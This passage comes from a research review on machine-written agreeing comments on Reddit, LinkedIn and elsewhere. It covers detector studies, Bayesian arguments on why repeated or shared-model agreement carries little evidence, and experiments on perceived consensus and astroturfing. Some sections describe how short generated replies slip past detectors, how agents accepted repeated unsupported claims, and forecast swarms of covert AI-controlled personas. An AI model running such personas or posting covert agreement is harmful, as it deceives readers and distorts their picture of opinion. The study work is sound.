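About 2% of active users posted all of the flagged comments. The detector flagged as machine-written roughly a fifth of the comments these users posted after the first wave of adoption. That looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than fully automated accounts, although the detector's threshold is so strict that an automated account would also look partly human.

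### Two newer Reddit studies

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied whether people had stopped asking each other for advice. They couldn't tell from post counts alone, because machine-written posts might have replaced human ones. So they compared advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities, where they expected chatbots to replace fewer posts.

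They never labelled any single text as machine-written. Instead they took each group's average detector score, $d$, before ChatGPT (January 2021 to November 2022) and well after it (January 2024 to November 2025), and calculated

$$\text{extra machine share} = \frac{(d_{\text{advice, after}} - d_{\text{advice, before}}) - (d_{\text{hobby, after}} - d_{\text{hobby, before}})}{S}$$

Here $S$ is the difference in score between known machine-written text and human text. A detector that always scores some group of writers too high does so in both periods, so the subtraction removes that error. For posts, the numerator was 0.053. Dividing it by 2.48, the value of $S$ for text by GPT-4o, shows that the share of machine-written posts rose about 2.1 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Using the values of $S$ for three other models gave differences of up to 3.4 points.

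Comments showed no such rise. The researchers scored 223,775 comments of at least 200 characters. With Binoculars, their better detector, the difference was about half a percentage point in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reddit could still have had machine-written comments in 2025, because the subtraction would also remove them if they became equally common in both kinds of community.

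The detector calibration may be the more important result. Ibrahim and Zaki gave four models real Reddit posts and had each write replies, much as someone might paste a post into a chatbot. They then measured how often a detector scored a machine reply above a human one, where 50% is chance. Fast-DetectGPT did so 79% of the time for GPT-4o, but only 55% to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Binoculars reached 94% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers considered it too weak to use on DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

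La Cava and colleagues used the detector Fast-DetectGPT. The comments they analyzed were longer, which made them easier to classify, and many dated from when people had older models. Still, a low count from this detector is weak evidence that people rarely post machine-written replies, and that evidence gets weaker as models improve.

In the second study, *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) counted 3,389 bot accounts, compiled from public lists on which Reddit users rate automated accounts as "good bot" or "bad bot". They sorted the accounts into 18 types, including moderators, conversational bots and bots for gaming or politics. The number of active bots peaked around the COVID-19 pandemic and has been falling since early 2022.

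This doesn't show that machine-written agreement has declined. The list contains accounts that at least ten user votes had identified as bots, and most of them are openly automated. The researchers say they probably undercount covert malicious bots, which may delete their accounts before collecting ten votes. The method also doesn't classify someone who pastes in a chatbot's compliment as a bot.

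Digg, a site where members share and vote on links, said in a post quoted by Fortune that AI agents and automated accounts appeared within hours of its beta launch. This is one company's account of its own experience, and it includes no figure for how common these accounts were.

### Do the machine-written comments agree?

La Cava and colleagues come closest to showing how much machine-written agreement is posted. They used classifiers that detect social signals to compare comments flagged as machine-written with human ones. The machine-written comments scored higher on "status" (admiration and appreciation) in all five kinds of community, and higher on "support" (empathy and warmth) in the information, support and chat communities.

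In discussion communities, human comments scored higher than machine-written ones on both support and conflict. The conflict result fits the Reddit experiment by Cirulli and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rarely objected to anything. This evidence suggests that machine-written comments in a debate are more likely than human ones to express admiration and less likely to be argumentative, but they aren't warmer.

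The scoring method makes these results hard to interpret. A comment scores zero unless one of its sentences ranks in the top 15% for the signal being measured. Above that threshold, the score depends only on the comment's length, and shorter comments score higher. The published comparison leaves out comments that scored zero, so it can't show how often machine-written comments express admiration. An estimate of machine-written praise would need that frequency, and admiration is also not the same as agreement.

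Reddit users generally scored the flagged comments no lower than human ones. La Cava and colleagues compared votes (upvotes minus downvotes) in 102 cases, each covering one community in one month. They found no consistent difference in 76. The flagged comments did better in 25 of the other 26, including two months in r/politics shortly before the 2024 US election. Upvotes tend to make a comment more visible, so the flagged comments may have reached a disproportionate number of readers. But they were also longer than the human ones, and the researchers matched comments only by community and month, so length or topic may explain the extra votes.

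The evidence on agreement itself is mostly descriptive. Commsrisk describes a LinkedIn account that posted an extraordinary number of comments day after day, all following one formula. Each began with a positive statement, usually with an exclamation mark, and some added a sentence that rearranged words from the post. A post offering to show readers how to use A/B testing would get a reply like "That was a great example of A/B testing". Some recipients thanked the account for its interest. These comments are the kind this report covers, but they come from one account, which someone noticed because it was so crude.

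### The short replies that the counts leave out

That example is eight words long, so Pangram, La Cava and colleagues, and Ibrahim and Zaki would all have excluded it. All three counts would also miss the Philippine marketing firm's short political comments. The researchers had good reason to set a minimum length, because detectors need a certain amount of text. But the minimum removes most of the comments on Reddit. In the later period, only about 44% of comments in the advice communities and 27% in the hobby communities reached even 200 characters.

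Leaving out comments under 50 words could bias the results in either direction. In Pangram's data, longer texts were more likely to be AI-generated on every platform except Substack, and 404 Media suggests that people seldom bother to generate a reply of a few words. If that pattern holds below 50 words, the true rate across all comments is lower than the published rates. It probably holds for someone typing by hand. It may not hold for people using reply assistants that offer a ready-made comment at a click, or for operators who want many plausible voices, because a short compliment takes them no effort and is the hardest kind of comment to detect.

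Even an accurate average would be little help in judging a single thread. Suppose that each of the twelve replies to the translation proposal had the same chance of being machine-written, independently of the others. At Pangram's rate for Reddit replies, 1.9%, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one was machine-written. At 25%, a plausible rate for longer LinkedIn comments, that chance would be about 97%, and on average three of the twelve would be machine-written.

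Machine-written replies are unevenly spread. A small group of users posted all the flagged comments in the 51 Reddit communities, and an operator has reason to post many replies together. Viewers of the Philippine operation's TikTok channels could have seen dozens of its comments, while most other TikTok users would have seen none.

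## Why agreement counts as evidence only when voices are independent

The undecided member can't tell which replies a model wrote, but she can work out how strong they would be as evidence if a model wrote them and if people did. Counting agreement is usually a sensible way to learn, because when members form their views separately, their mistakes tend to cancel out. This works only to the extent that they are independent voices, meaning commenters who neither copied one another nor drew on a common source.

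### One thread in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For a supportive reply, it is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{supportive reply, if most members back the plan})}{P(\text{supportive reply, if most don't})}$$

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that most of her community backs a translation plan. She thinks a reply will be supportive with probability 0.7 if most members back it and 0.4 if they don't. One supportive reply multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises the probability from 50% to about 64%. Eight independent supportive replies multiply the odds by $1.75^8$, or about 88, and raise the probability to about 99%.

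Suppose that one member posted all eight replies under different names. Once the reader has seen one of them, the other seven add no evidence, because they would have appeared whatever everyone else thought. All eight together should raise her estimate only to 64%. If the replies came from a program that supports every post, she should stay at 50%, because the program would have written the same replies under an unpopular plan, which makes both probabilities in the fraction 1.

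In practice she won't know who wrote the replies. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a program wrote all eight, and that otherwise they are independent. Her odds should then change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7^8}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4^8} \approx 1.5$$

This gives a probability of about 60%, so a 10% suspicion removes most of the value of eight replies. Even a 1% suspicion reduces the probability from 99% to 86%. The effect is so large because eight independent commenters would all support the plan only about 6% of the time, even if most members back it, whereas the program would produce eight supportive replies every time.

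Machine-written replies do far more damage to what readers can learn when an operator fills one thread with them than when the same number are scattered over many threads. If each reply separately had a 10% chance of coming from the program, the expected number of machine-written replies would be the same, but the eight replies would still justify about 98% confidence.

Copying matters less for some questions than for others. If the same newsletter convinced eight members to support a plan, the plan has eight real supporters. But their support is a poor guide to what members who don't read the newsletter think, and it may be no more evidence that the plan is good than the newsletter's argument alone.

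### Counting voices that are partly independent

Most commenters are neither fully independent nor exact copies of one another. A standard formula converts $n$ partly dependent voices into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two voices, from 0 for independent voices to 1 for copies. The formula follows from a setup that Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, used for an experiment. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error that everyone in the group shares and an error of its own. Averaging cancels the separate errors but leaves the shared one. If each estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $r$ of that is shared, the average of $n$ estimates has variance

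$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{effective}}}$$

For the twelve replies to the translation proposal, this gives:

| Correlation $r$ | Effective number of voices, $n = 12$ | Limit as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between voices removes most of a crowd's value as evidence. At $r = 0.2$, twelve voices provide less evidence than four independent ones, and a million would provide no more than five. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), a theoretical paper on social networks, also notes that when every pair of signals has at least some minimum correlation, even infinitely many signals provide only a limited amount of information.

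The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only approximate for supportive replies. Its result never falls below one voice, because the formula assumes that each voice carries some information. It therefore overcounts a program that agrees with everything, which should count as zero voices however many accounts it uses.

### Why accounts that share a model are not independent

Suppose twelve members who have never spoken to each other paste the proposal into the same chatbot and ask for a comment. Every account belongs to a real person, but all the drafts come from one model and draw on the same proposal. If the model's training left it too optimistic about translation projects, that optimism will tend to appear in all twelve drafts.

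The drafts will still look different because chatbots choose words partly at random. One draft may open with accessibility and another with growth. Generating another draft doesn't give the model any new information about the budget, though a reader could easily mistake the variety for a range of opinions.

Members who use the model only for editing keep more of their independence. In the network calculation by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the writing tool keeps a fraction $m$ of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own. If the reader is as unsure about the tool's leaning as about any one member's error, the correlation between comments is

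$$r = \frac{(1-m)^2}{m^2+(1-m)^2}$$

If a tool keeps 90% of each opinion, $r \approx 0.01$, and twelve comments still count as between ten and eleven independent ones. At 70% they count as 4.4, and at 50% as only 1.8. On these assumptions, light editing only slightly reduces the evidence a reader gets from the twelve comments, but a tool that supplies half of each opinion removes most of it.

Using several different models would probably help only partly, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and each would be given the same proposal. A community whose members all read one newsletter has the same problem, but members may know about the newsletter, whereas a comment rarely shows which model its author used. The size of $r$ in a thread has to be measured, and it would depend heavily on how often people rewrite or reject the drafts they get.

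AI agents that read one another's reports face the same counting problem. Boots (2026) writes in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that three publishers drawing on one assertion still provide only one root of evidence. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-4B, the agents treated an unsupported claim as verified 78.3% of the time when several publishers repeated it and 75.0% when the reports came from one publisher. These rates aren't clearly different, but the agents accepted the claim so readily from one publisher that the test provides little evidence about whether they can resist apparent agreement.

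### Experiments on one repeated voice

People often count repeated or related opinions as if each were separate evidence. This is called correlation neglect, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the economic theory, describes it as a type of double-counting.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested what happens when one person repeats himself. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners and showed them comments in favour of preserving open land. Some students read one comment by a man called Jim, others read three by Jim, and a third group read the same three attributed to Jim, Mark and John. The students estimated what percentage of New Jersey homeowners supported preservation. The average estimate was 56.9% after one comment, 66.0% after three comments by Jim,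 and 72.2% after comments by three people.

Jim's repetition therefore raised estimates about 59% as much as two additional people did. The paper reports that, across its studies, one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people, but that figure appears to compare the estimates themselves, not the increases. By the same measure, a single comment by Jim was already 79% as influential as three people.

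Weaver and colleagues tested whether students had assumed that Jim kept repeating himself because the group agreed with him. They showed 305 students an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Half saw the e-mail three times on the page, as if the software had duplicated it. They estimated that 44.2% of party members shared the writer's view, compared with 38.3% among students who saw it once. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly reported that the statements were identical and came from one person. The researchers think repetition makes an opinion familiar, and an opinion that comes to mind easily seems common. In another of their experiments, students who had read Jim's three comments were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature".

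Knowing a group offers some protection against mistaking one member's repetition for wide support, though the protection may not last. One person's repeated plea for a more moderate position on abortion raised students' estimates of support from 42.7% to 62.8% for a Belgian party they did not know, but had no effect for the Republican Party, whose position they already knew. Similarly, one student's repeated support for new professional schools did not affect Princeton students' estimates when they answered immediately. But when they answered after reading an unrelated article for about five minutes, repetition raised their estimate of student support from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. All the participants were students reading short invented scenarios, and few of their estimates had any consequences. If the results carry over to online forums, newcomers would be the easiest to mislead,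 and long-standing members might still be misled once they had forgotten who said what.

Repetition also makes claims seem truer. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed news headlines three times to 718 people across three experiments. People rated the repeated headlines as truer than new ones by about the same amount whether one social media user or several had shared them, and whether or not the wording changed. The repetitions were scattered among other headlines, so people may not have kept track of who had shared what.

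### Experiments on a shared source

A reader may do better when she can see the sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people articles that named their sources and asked how far they agreed with the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main design, four articles predicted that Japan's economy would improve and one predicted that it wouldn't. The four positive articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one. A comparison group read only one article on each side. Each experiment had 240 participants, and the table shows how far agreement rose above the comparison group's level.

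| Subject | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | 15 points | 13 points |
| A Swedish tax plan, student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, sources recalled first | 14 points | 11 points |
| A bear at a school, news articles | 23 points | 4 points |

Participants could generally identify the sources they had read, so inattention doesn't explain the results. In another experiment, the researchers first asked which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose a shared source. Among those who chose separate sources, their agreement then rose by 20 points with separate sources and 14 with a shared one. That six-point gap wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 80 people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

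The bear experiment shows that people can discount copied reports. If four articles quote the only student who saw the bear, readers seem to understand that there is just one witness. They are much worse at discounting copies when the subject is a forecast or a policy, where it is less obvious what an additional source would add. A proposal to spend money on translation is more like the tax plan than the bear sighting, so readers may have the same difficulty with copied comments about it.

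Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) had 75 people judge 60 claims from mock social media posts. Nearly everyone moved towards the majority. Only about a third responded to whether the posts shared a source, and a quarter of those were more convinced when they did. A small average difference can therefore hide people who reason in opposite ways. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a related journal paper with 78 participants, also found that most people were insensitive to whether sources were independent.

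In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used too few repetitions. They showed people up to ten mock posts in which experts supported genetically modified crops, and in a second experiment up to ten in which experts opposed them. After the first few posts, one expert cited repeatedly was as persuasive as several different experts. With more posts, participants' confidence kept rising when the experts were different but levelled off when the same expert was repeated. The two experiments had final samples of 132 and 146 people, and both were about genetically modified crops. The researchers also excluded participants who misremembered which experts the posts had cited, and these people may be the most likely to mistake one source for several.

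This is good news for readers who can see the common source. Every post in those experiments named its expert, so by the tenth post the repetition was hard to miss. When machine-written replies appear under twelve different names, readers have no such sign that the replies share a source.

### Correlation neglect when people know the rules

Economists have found the same error in experiments with numbers, where the correct answer is known. According to Hossain and Okui, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that people neglect the overlap when the same information reaches them more than once, and suggested that drawing attention to it may help. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) describes this neglect as prevalent even in simple settings where the overlap is mechanical. It also cites a field experiment in which people who repeatedly heard from the same neighbours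 failed to allow for redundant information.

Hossain and Okui asked participants to predict a fictitious company's earnings from ten forecasts, told them exactly how the forecasts arose, and rewarded accuracy. In the condition with the strongest correlation, some forecasts shared 94% of their error variance, so five of them were worth little more than one. Participants still gave these forecasts too much weight, but they gave too little to forecasts that shared only about 6% of theirs. To explain both errors, Hossain and Okui propose that people almost completely ignore correlation but also underrate how much averaging reduces error.

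The researchers then showed each participant the average prediction of everyone in the session. The best strategy was roughly to adopt that average, but people still gave their own prediction a weight of 19% to 26%. So people can undervalue a crowd whose members have separate information, as well as overvalue one whose members repeat the same information.

Flattery may make people slightly worse at recognising that matching opinions share a source. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, gave people a short IQ test and then two reports on whether they had scored in the top half. Each report was right two times in three, and there was an even chance that the second merely repeated the first. For someone who initially saw an even chance of being in the top half, two matching reports should raise the chance of a repeat from 50% to 64%. Participants generally raised it too little, and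 the error was about four percentage points larger when the reports were favourable. The difference disappeared when the reports concerned a random draw instead of their own ability, and it was too small to noticeably change what people believed about their scores. The author of a proposal might also be a little slow to suspect that twelve compliments have one source, though the experiment didn't test that.

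### When a shared source deserves extra trust

Relying on one source isn't always a mistake. Yousif and colleagues point out that journalists may check an expert's credentials before quoting them, so four articles citing the same economist could be a sign that she is unusually good. They tried to rule this out by using student essays, but students may also have picked the source they found most persuasive. Connor Desai and colleagues report that participants in earlier studies gave as a reason that a frequently cited source is especially credible. People may also doubt that different experts are independent, since economists often use the same data.

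A calculation shows how strong this defence can be. Suppose an ordinary expert is right two times in three about a yes-or-no question, and an outstanding one nine times in ten. If both answers start out equally likely, four ordinary experts who agree independently justify about 94% confidence, while one outstanding expert justifies 90%. So if being chosen by four careful journalists shows that an expert is outstanding, readers should be nearly as confident in that expert's answer as in one that four ordinary experts reached independently. But more citations of the same expert could never raise their confidence above 90%, whereas more independent experts who agreed would keep adding evidence. People who reason this way would show the levelling off that Connor Desai and colleagues observed.

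The defence works only if somebody chose the source for its quality, so it doesn't cover the duplicated e-mail, which nobody chose to repeat. It also applies only weakly to twelve members who used the same chatbot because it was free or built into the site, since their choice isn't evidence that the chatbot judges translation budgets well. A member does add some judgment of her own if she reads the draft critically and would have thrown it away had the costs looked wrong.

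## What slanted and fake comments do to readers' picture of opinion

Readers may count one source several times, or they may pay little attention to comments. To measure the effect of comments, researchers show people the same post with different comments beneath it. In the experiments below, the comments came from researchers or real social media users, so the results show the effect of which side a thread takes, not of machine authorship. In most of these experiments, comments changed the consensus readers perceived. They had less effect on readers' own opinions, and two experiments suggest that supportive comments may have little more effect than an empty comment section.

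### Ten comments under a climate post

In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) gave 393 American adults one of two blog posts. One presented evidence that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, and the other presented familiar arguments against that claim. Ten polite comments from ten invented people appeared below the post, and the commenters either all accepted or all rejected climate science. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers supported the post's argument, and gave their own views on a five-point scale.

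| Post and comments | Estimated support among readers | Own support for the post | Own acceptance of climate science | Estimated agreement among climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science post, agreeing comments | 64.7% | 3.44 | 3.41 | 66.5% |
| Science post, opposing comments | 48.1% | 3.05 | 3.40 | 62.1% |
| Contrarian post, agreeing comments | 63.5% | 3.46 | 2.99 | 52.3% |
| Contrarian post, opposing comments | 47.8% | 3.10 | 3.19 | 58.5% |

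Participants estimated that support among readers was about 16 points higher when comments agreed with the post than when they opposed it, whichever post they read. Participants' own support for the post also rose, by almost 0.4 points.

Someone who took the ten comments as a fair sample of all readers would have moved much further than 16 points. To see how much weight people gave the comments, one can treat each estimate as an average of a prior guess and what the comments show:

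$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{prior guess} + w\times\text{share of comments that agree}$$

Going from no agreeing comments to all agreeing raises the estimate by $100w$ points. For the science post, that gives $w \approx 0.17$ and a prior guess of about 58%. On average, therefore, participants gave the ten comments about a sixth of the weight and their own expectations the rest, though some may have ignored the comments while others relied on them heavily.

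Every participant saw comments. The experiment therefore can't show whether agreement raised the estimates, opposition lowered them, or both.

### From perceived consensus to belief

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that comments influence belief by changing how many other readers seem to agree. Their experiment provides much stronger evidence that comments change perceived agreement than that perceived agreement changes belief. In the full sample, comments had no measurable effect on acceptance of climate science.

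The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through another variable. They found a small indirect effect. Comments accepting the science raised perceived consensus for it, and higher perceived consensus went with greater acceptance. From this model they calculated that contrarian comments under the science post would lower acceptance by 0.13 points, enough to move some neutral readers towards rejection. But the measured difference between those two groups was only 0.01 points. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily hide an effect of 0.13 points, but the experiment doesn't directly show one.

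The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the comments at random but couldn't assign people's estimates of what other readers thought. Someone who accepts climate science may assume that others do too, a habit that Lu and Tu (2024), in *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication*, describe as "looking-glass perception". Perceived consensus and belief would then be correlated even if perceived consensus had no influence on belief. The researchers also dropped the non-significant paths from their first model before fitting the final one, so they tested the final model on the same data they had used to choose it.

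Comments did affect climate views among the 183 participants who spent between 100 seconds and half an hour reading them. Perhaps comments persuade only people who actually read them. But the comments may also have influenced who kept reading, in which case the careful readers of one thread can't be fairly compared with those of another.

In their own experiment, in September 2020, Lu and Tu found a similar gap between beliefs about others and personal intentions. They showed 522 people a post promoting face masks, with comments for or against. The comments had an estimated effect of 1.49 on how much participants thought the post would influence others, and only 0.07 on their own intention to wear a mask, though the two scales may not be comparable. Rude comments also lowered that intention. If this holds more widely, machine-written approval may be more persuasive because it is polite. The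 experiment again relied on mediation analysis and had no group that saw the post without comments.

### Supportive comments compared with none

An undecided forum member might see twelve supportive replies under a proposal that would otherwise have had none. Two experiments come closer to making that comparison.

Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) ran the first, in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*. They showed 730 people misleading headlines under one of five conditions: with comments implying that the commenters believed the headline, with comments implying that they didn't, with a high percentage of earlier participants who had believed it, with a low percentage, or with nothing added. Participants judged how reliable each headline was and how many people in general would believe it.

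| What accompanied the headline | Perceived consensus | Own rating of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Believing comments | 54.8 | 2.48 |
| Doubting comments | 44.8 | 2.30 |
| High percentage of believers | 61.2 | 2.83 |
| Low percentage of believers | 32.4 | 2.23 |
| Nothing | 49.4 | 2.34 |

Estimates from people who read believing comments and people who read doubting comments differed by ten points, which gives a weight of about 0.10 in the formula above. The formula also implies a prior guess of 49.8, close to the 49.4 from people who saw no comments. Both kinds of comment therefore seem to have moved estimates by roughly five points, in opposite directions. Neither shift was statistically significant in the full sample. Among participants who passed an attention check, believing comments raised perceived consensus by a statistically significant 8.6 points compared with no comments.

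Percentages had a much larger effect than comments on both perceived consensus and people's own judgments. This makes sense because a percentage covers everyone the researchers asked, while a comment section shows only those who chose to write. In a separate experiment with 628 people, counts of likes, shares and comments had no effect on perceived consensus. Earlier research summarised in *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* also found that comments influenced perceived public opinion more than likes and dislikes did. A fake comment may therefore distort a reader's picture of public opinion more than a fake like does.

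Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, surveyed 3,868 Americans. Each participant saw three posts promoting racial justice, either without comments or with two real Facebook comments under each post, all supportive or all opposing. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations. Opposing comments shifted attitudes away from the posts by 0.12 standard deviations. They also lowered, by 5.3 percentage points from 73%, the share of people willing to donate lottery winnings to the organisation behind the posts.

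Donati and Song explain this difference with a model in which a reader's attitude is an average of the position of the post, $P$, and that of the comments, $C$:

$$\text{attitude} = (1-a)P + aC$$

Here $a$ is the share of the reader's attention that goes to the comments. Comments that restate the post have $C = P$, so her attitude stays at $P$ however closely she reads them. Opposing comments pull her attitude away from $P$ and attract more attention because they contrast with the post. Under this model, agreeable replies should do little to make a proposal more convincing. They could still affect perceived consensus, because a reply that adds no new position can look like one more supporter.

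The survey also measured perceived consensus by offering participants up to a dollar for accurately estimating how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality. Democrats who saw opposing comments thought progressive views were less common. The change was smaller and not significant among Republicans, and absent among Independents. Yet opposing comments reduced donations among both Democrats and Republicans, so perceived consensus can't fully explain the drop. Some readers may have found the objections persuasive or lost trust in the organisation.

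### Fake comments about Russia

Experiments on astroturfing use comments that imitate those of a covert campaign. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021), 2,353 people read Facebook previews of news stories, written by the researchers, with two pro-Russian comments under each. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, describes these materials. The stories concerned the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas in Syria, and the 2016 American presidential election. The comments questioned whether Russia, or in the Syrian case the allied Syrian government, was responsible.

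These comments changed participants' opinions and made them less certain. Fake grassroots organisations can also reduce certainty. In an experiment, people who used their websites became less sure of the causes of global warming than people who used the websites of genuine groups.

A companion study by Zerback and Töpfl (2021), *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, measured how readers perceived public opinion on the same three issues. A few fake comments shifted those perceptions in the direction the comments favoured.

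Both studies tested whether warning people in advance would protect them. The method is called inoculation because it exposes people to a weakened form of the persuasion they are about to meet. There were three versions:

- a general warning that someone might try to change their views;
- a warning with a rebuttal of the argument that the fake comments would use;
- a warning with a rebuttal of different arguments.

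In both studies, only rebutting the same argument helped. EU vs Disinfo reports that the protection for people's own opinions was gone after two weeks. Still, an organisation may do better to warn people in advance about disinformation attacking it than to follow the common advice not to respond. Warnings worked better in an experiment with 534 people (Boman, 2023).

The fake comments probably persuaded people at least partly through their arguments. If they had worked only by making a view look popular, warnings that rebutted those arguments should have made little difference. It is less obvious why a rebuttal would also protect estimates of public opinion, but readers who find an argument weak may assume that other people will too.

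This makes the experiments an imperfect guide to agreeable replies. The fake comments contradicted the news story and gave readers a reason to doubt it. An agreeable reply such as "a thoughtful, well-structured proposal" supports the post and offers no argument to rebut, so a forum couldn't use the one kind of warning that worked. It could warn members that some comments might be fake, but general warnings did little in these experiments. The studies don't show whether marking the specific fake comments would work.

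### Readers of the thread and the wider public

The people who comment on a post, the people who read the thread, the members of the forum and the general public may all hold different views, so a reader can judge support for the post correctly in one group and misjudge it in another. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.06% of users of the website of National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, left comments. Even a thread there in which every comment was genuine would be weak evidence of what the other 99.94% thought.

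Participants in the climate experiment seem to have made some distinction of this kind. The comments moved their estimates of support among the post's readers by about 16 points, but those of agreement among scientists by only four to six points. The second effect was barely statistically significant and disappeared in a further analysis that used different methods. The comments contained little about scientists, so this result doesn't show how far readers would generalise from a thread to the public.

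Readers generalise to some extent from comments to the wider public, as shown by their estimates of general belief in Traberg and colleagues' experiment and of public opinion in Zerback and Töpfl's. Donati and Song found a more mixed result, perhaps because they asked about the other survey participants, whom readers would not expect to resemble the commenters on a Facebook post.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 British participants directly about the general public's opinion of universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants gave their own opinion, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and gave their opinion again. The comments were either two in favour and one against, one in favour and two against, or more neutral.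 Participants estimated public opinion only after reading the comments, so the study can't show how any individual's estimate changed.

Readers' own opinions changed little overall, and people often kept the position they had started with. Support for basic income, though, fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The balance of the threads probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers assigned the sets at random and the set leaning in favour offset the one leaning against. Some of the arguments may have been persuasive.

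The study's main purpose was to test whether language models could stand in for the participants. Six models each simulated every participant. The simulated participants gave neutral answers too often, including about the public's position, and changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, but in smaller steps. Simulated readers are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in experiments on perceived consensus.

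Which group matters depends on the decision. In a forum with forty active members, the people who read a proposal may be nearly the same as the people who vote on it, so anyone who misjudges support among readers will probably misjudge the vote too. In a public consultation on a policy affecting millions, an official could be right that most commenters oppose a plan and still know little about public opinion.

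### Why the effects are often small

People who already know where a group stands have little reason to change their estimate of its opinion because of what a few strangers say. This applies to the students in Weaver and colleagues' study who judged the Republican Party, and similarly to a reader who has seen a recent opinion poll.

Some readers may also distrust comment sections, and they have good reason to. Before their main experiments, Donati and Song advertised racial justice posts to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect real comments. Users in conservative areas commented more than those in progressive areas, and the comments there were overwhelmingly negative. Giving such comments only a tenth or a sixth of the weight may be a reasonable response to an unrepresentative sample. On average, participants in the climate experiment neither agreed nor disagreed that comments left their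 opinion of a blog post "completely unaffected".

Even accurate information about others may not change people's own views. A follow-up study in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* told Brazilians how many of their compatriots shared the majority view of climate change. This raised their estimates of that number by 10.8 percentage points compared with a control message. But in the main study, which covered several countries, such messages had no effect on most other outcomes.

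Outside the laboratory, many people never see the comments. Donati and Song also ran a field experiment with about a million Facebook users, who saw advertisements with or without comments. Only about 0.3% expanded an advertisement that had comments, although 86% of their survey respondents said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. Someone who opens a forum thread to decide how to vote is much more likely to read the replies than someone scrolling past an advertisement. The survey experiments may therefore be a better guide to forums than to Facebook feeds.

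The weights from the two comment experiments give a rough idea of what machine-written agreement could do to a divided thread. Suppose six members comment in support of the translation proposal and six comment against it, and then twelve supportive machine-written replies arrive. The share of supportive comments rises from 50% to 75%. With a weight between 0.10 and 0.17, the average reader's estimate of support would rise by about two and a half to four percentage points. That might matter in a close vote, but it wouldn't make the community look united.

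The calculation assumes the weight is the same in mixed threads as in unanimous ones. Lewandowsky and colleagues used only unanimous threads, and they ask whether a single dissenting comment might break the impression of consensus. If so, twelve compliments would do the most harm in a thread where nobody has objected, or where the compliments push the only objection out of sight.

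## What happens when the agreeing voices are machines

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that machine-written comments could distort perceived consensus far more than earlier campaigns did. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words and adapt to people's reactions, with little human help. A swarm could promote one view in many communities at once, and citizens would adjust their opinions to what looked like wide, independent agreement. They call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize", especially on platforms that reward coordinated messaging.

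The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| One operator posts machine-written comments through many personas | Observed, for example in the Philippine operation |
| Thousands of personas coordinate and adapt with little human help | Forecast |
| Readers take the personas for separate people | Observed for single personas, forecast for coordinated groups |
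| Readers raise their estimate of how many people agree | Observed with human-written comments |
| Readers change their own opinions to match | Mixed results, mostly small effects |
| The change affects elections or public decisions | Forecast |

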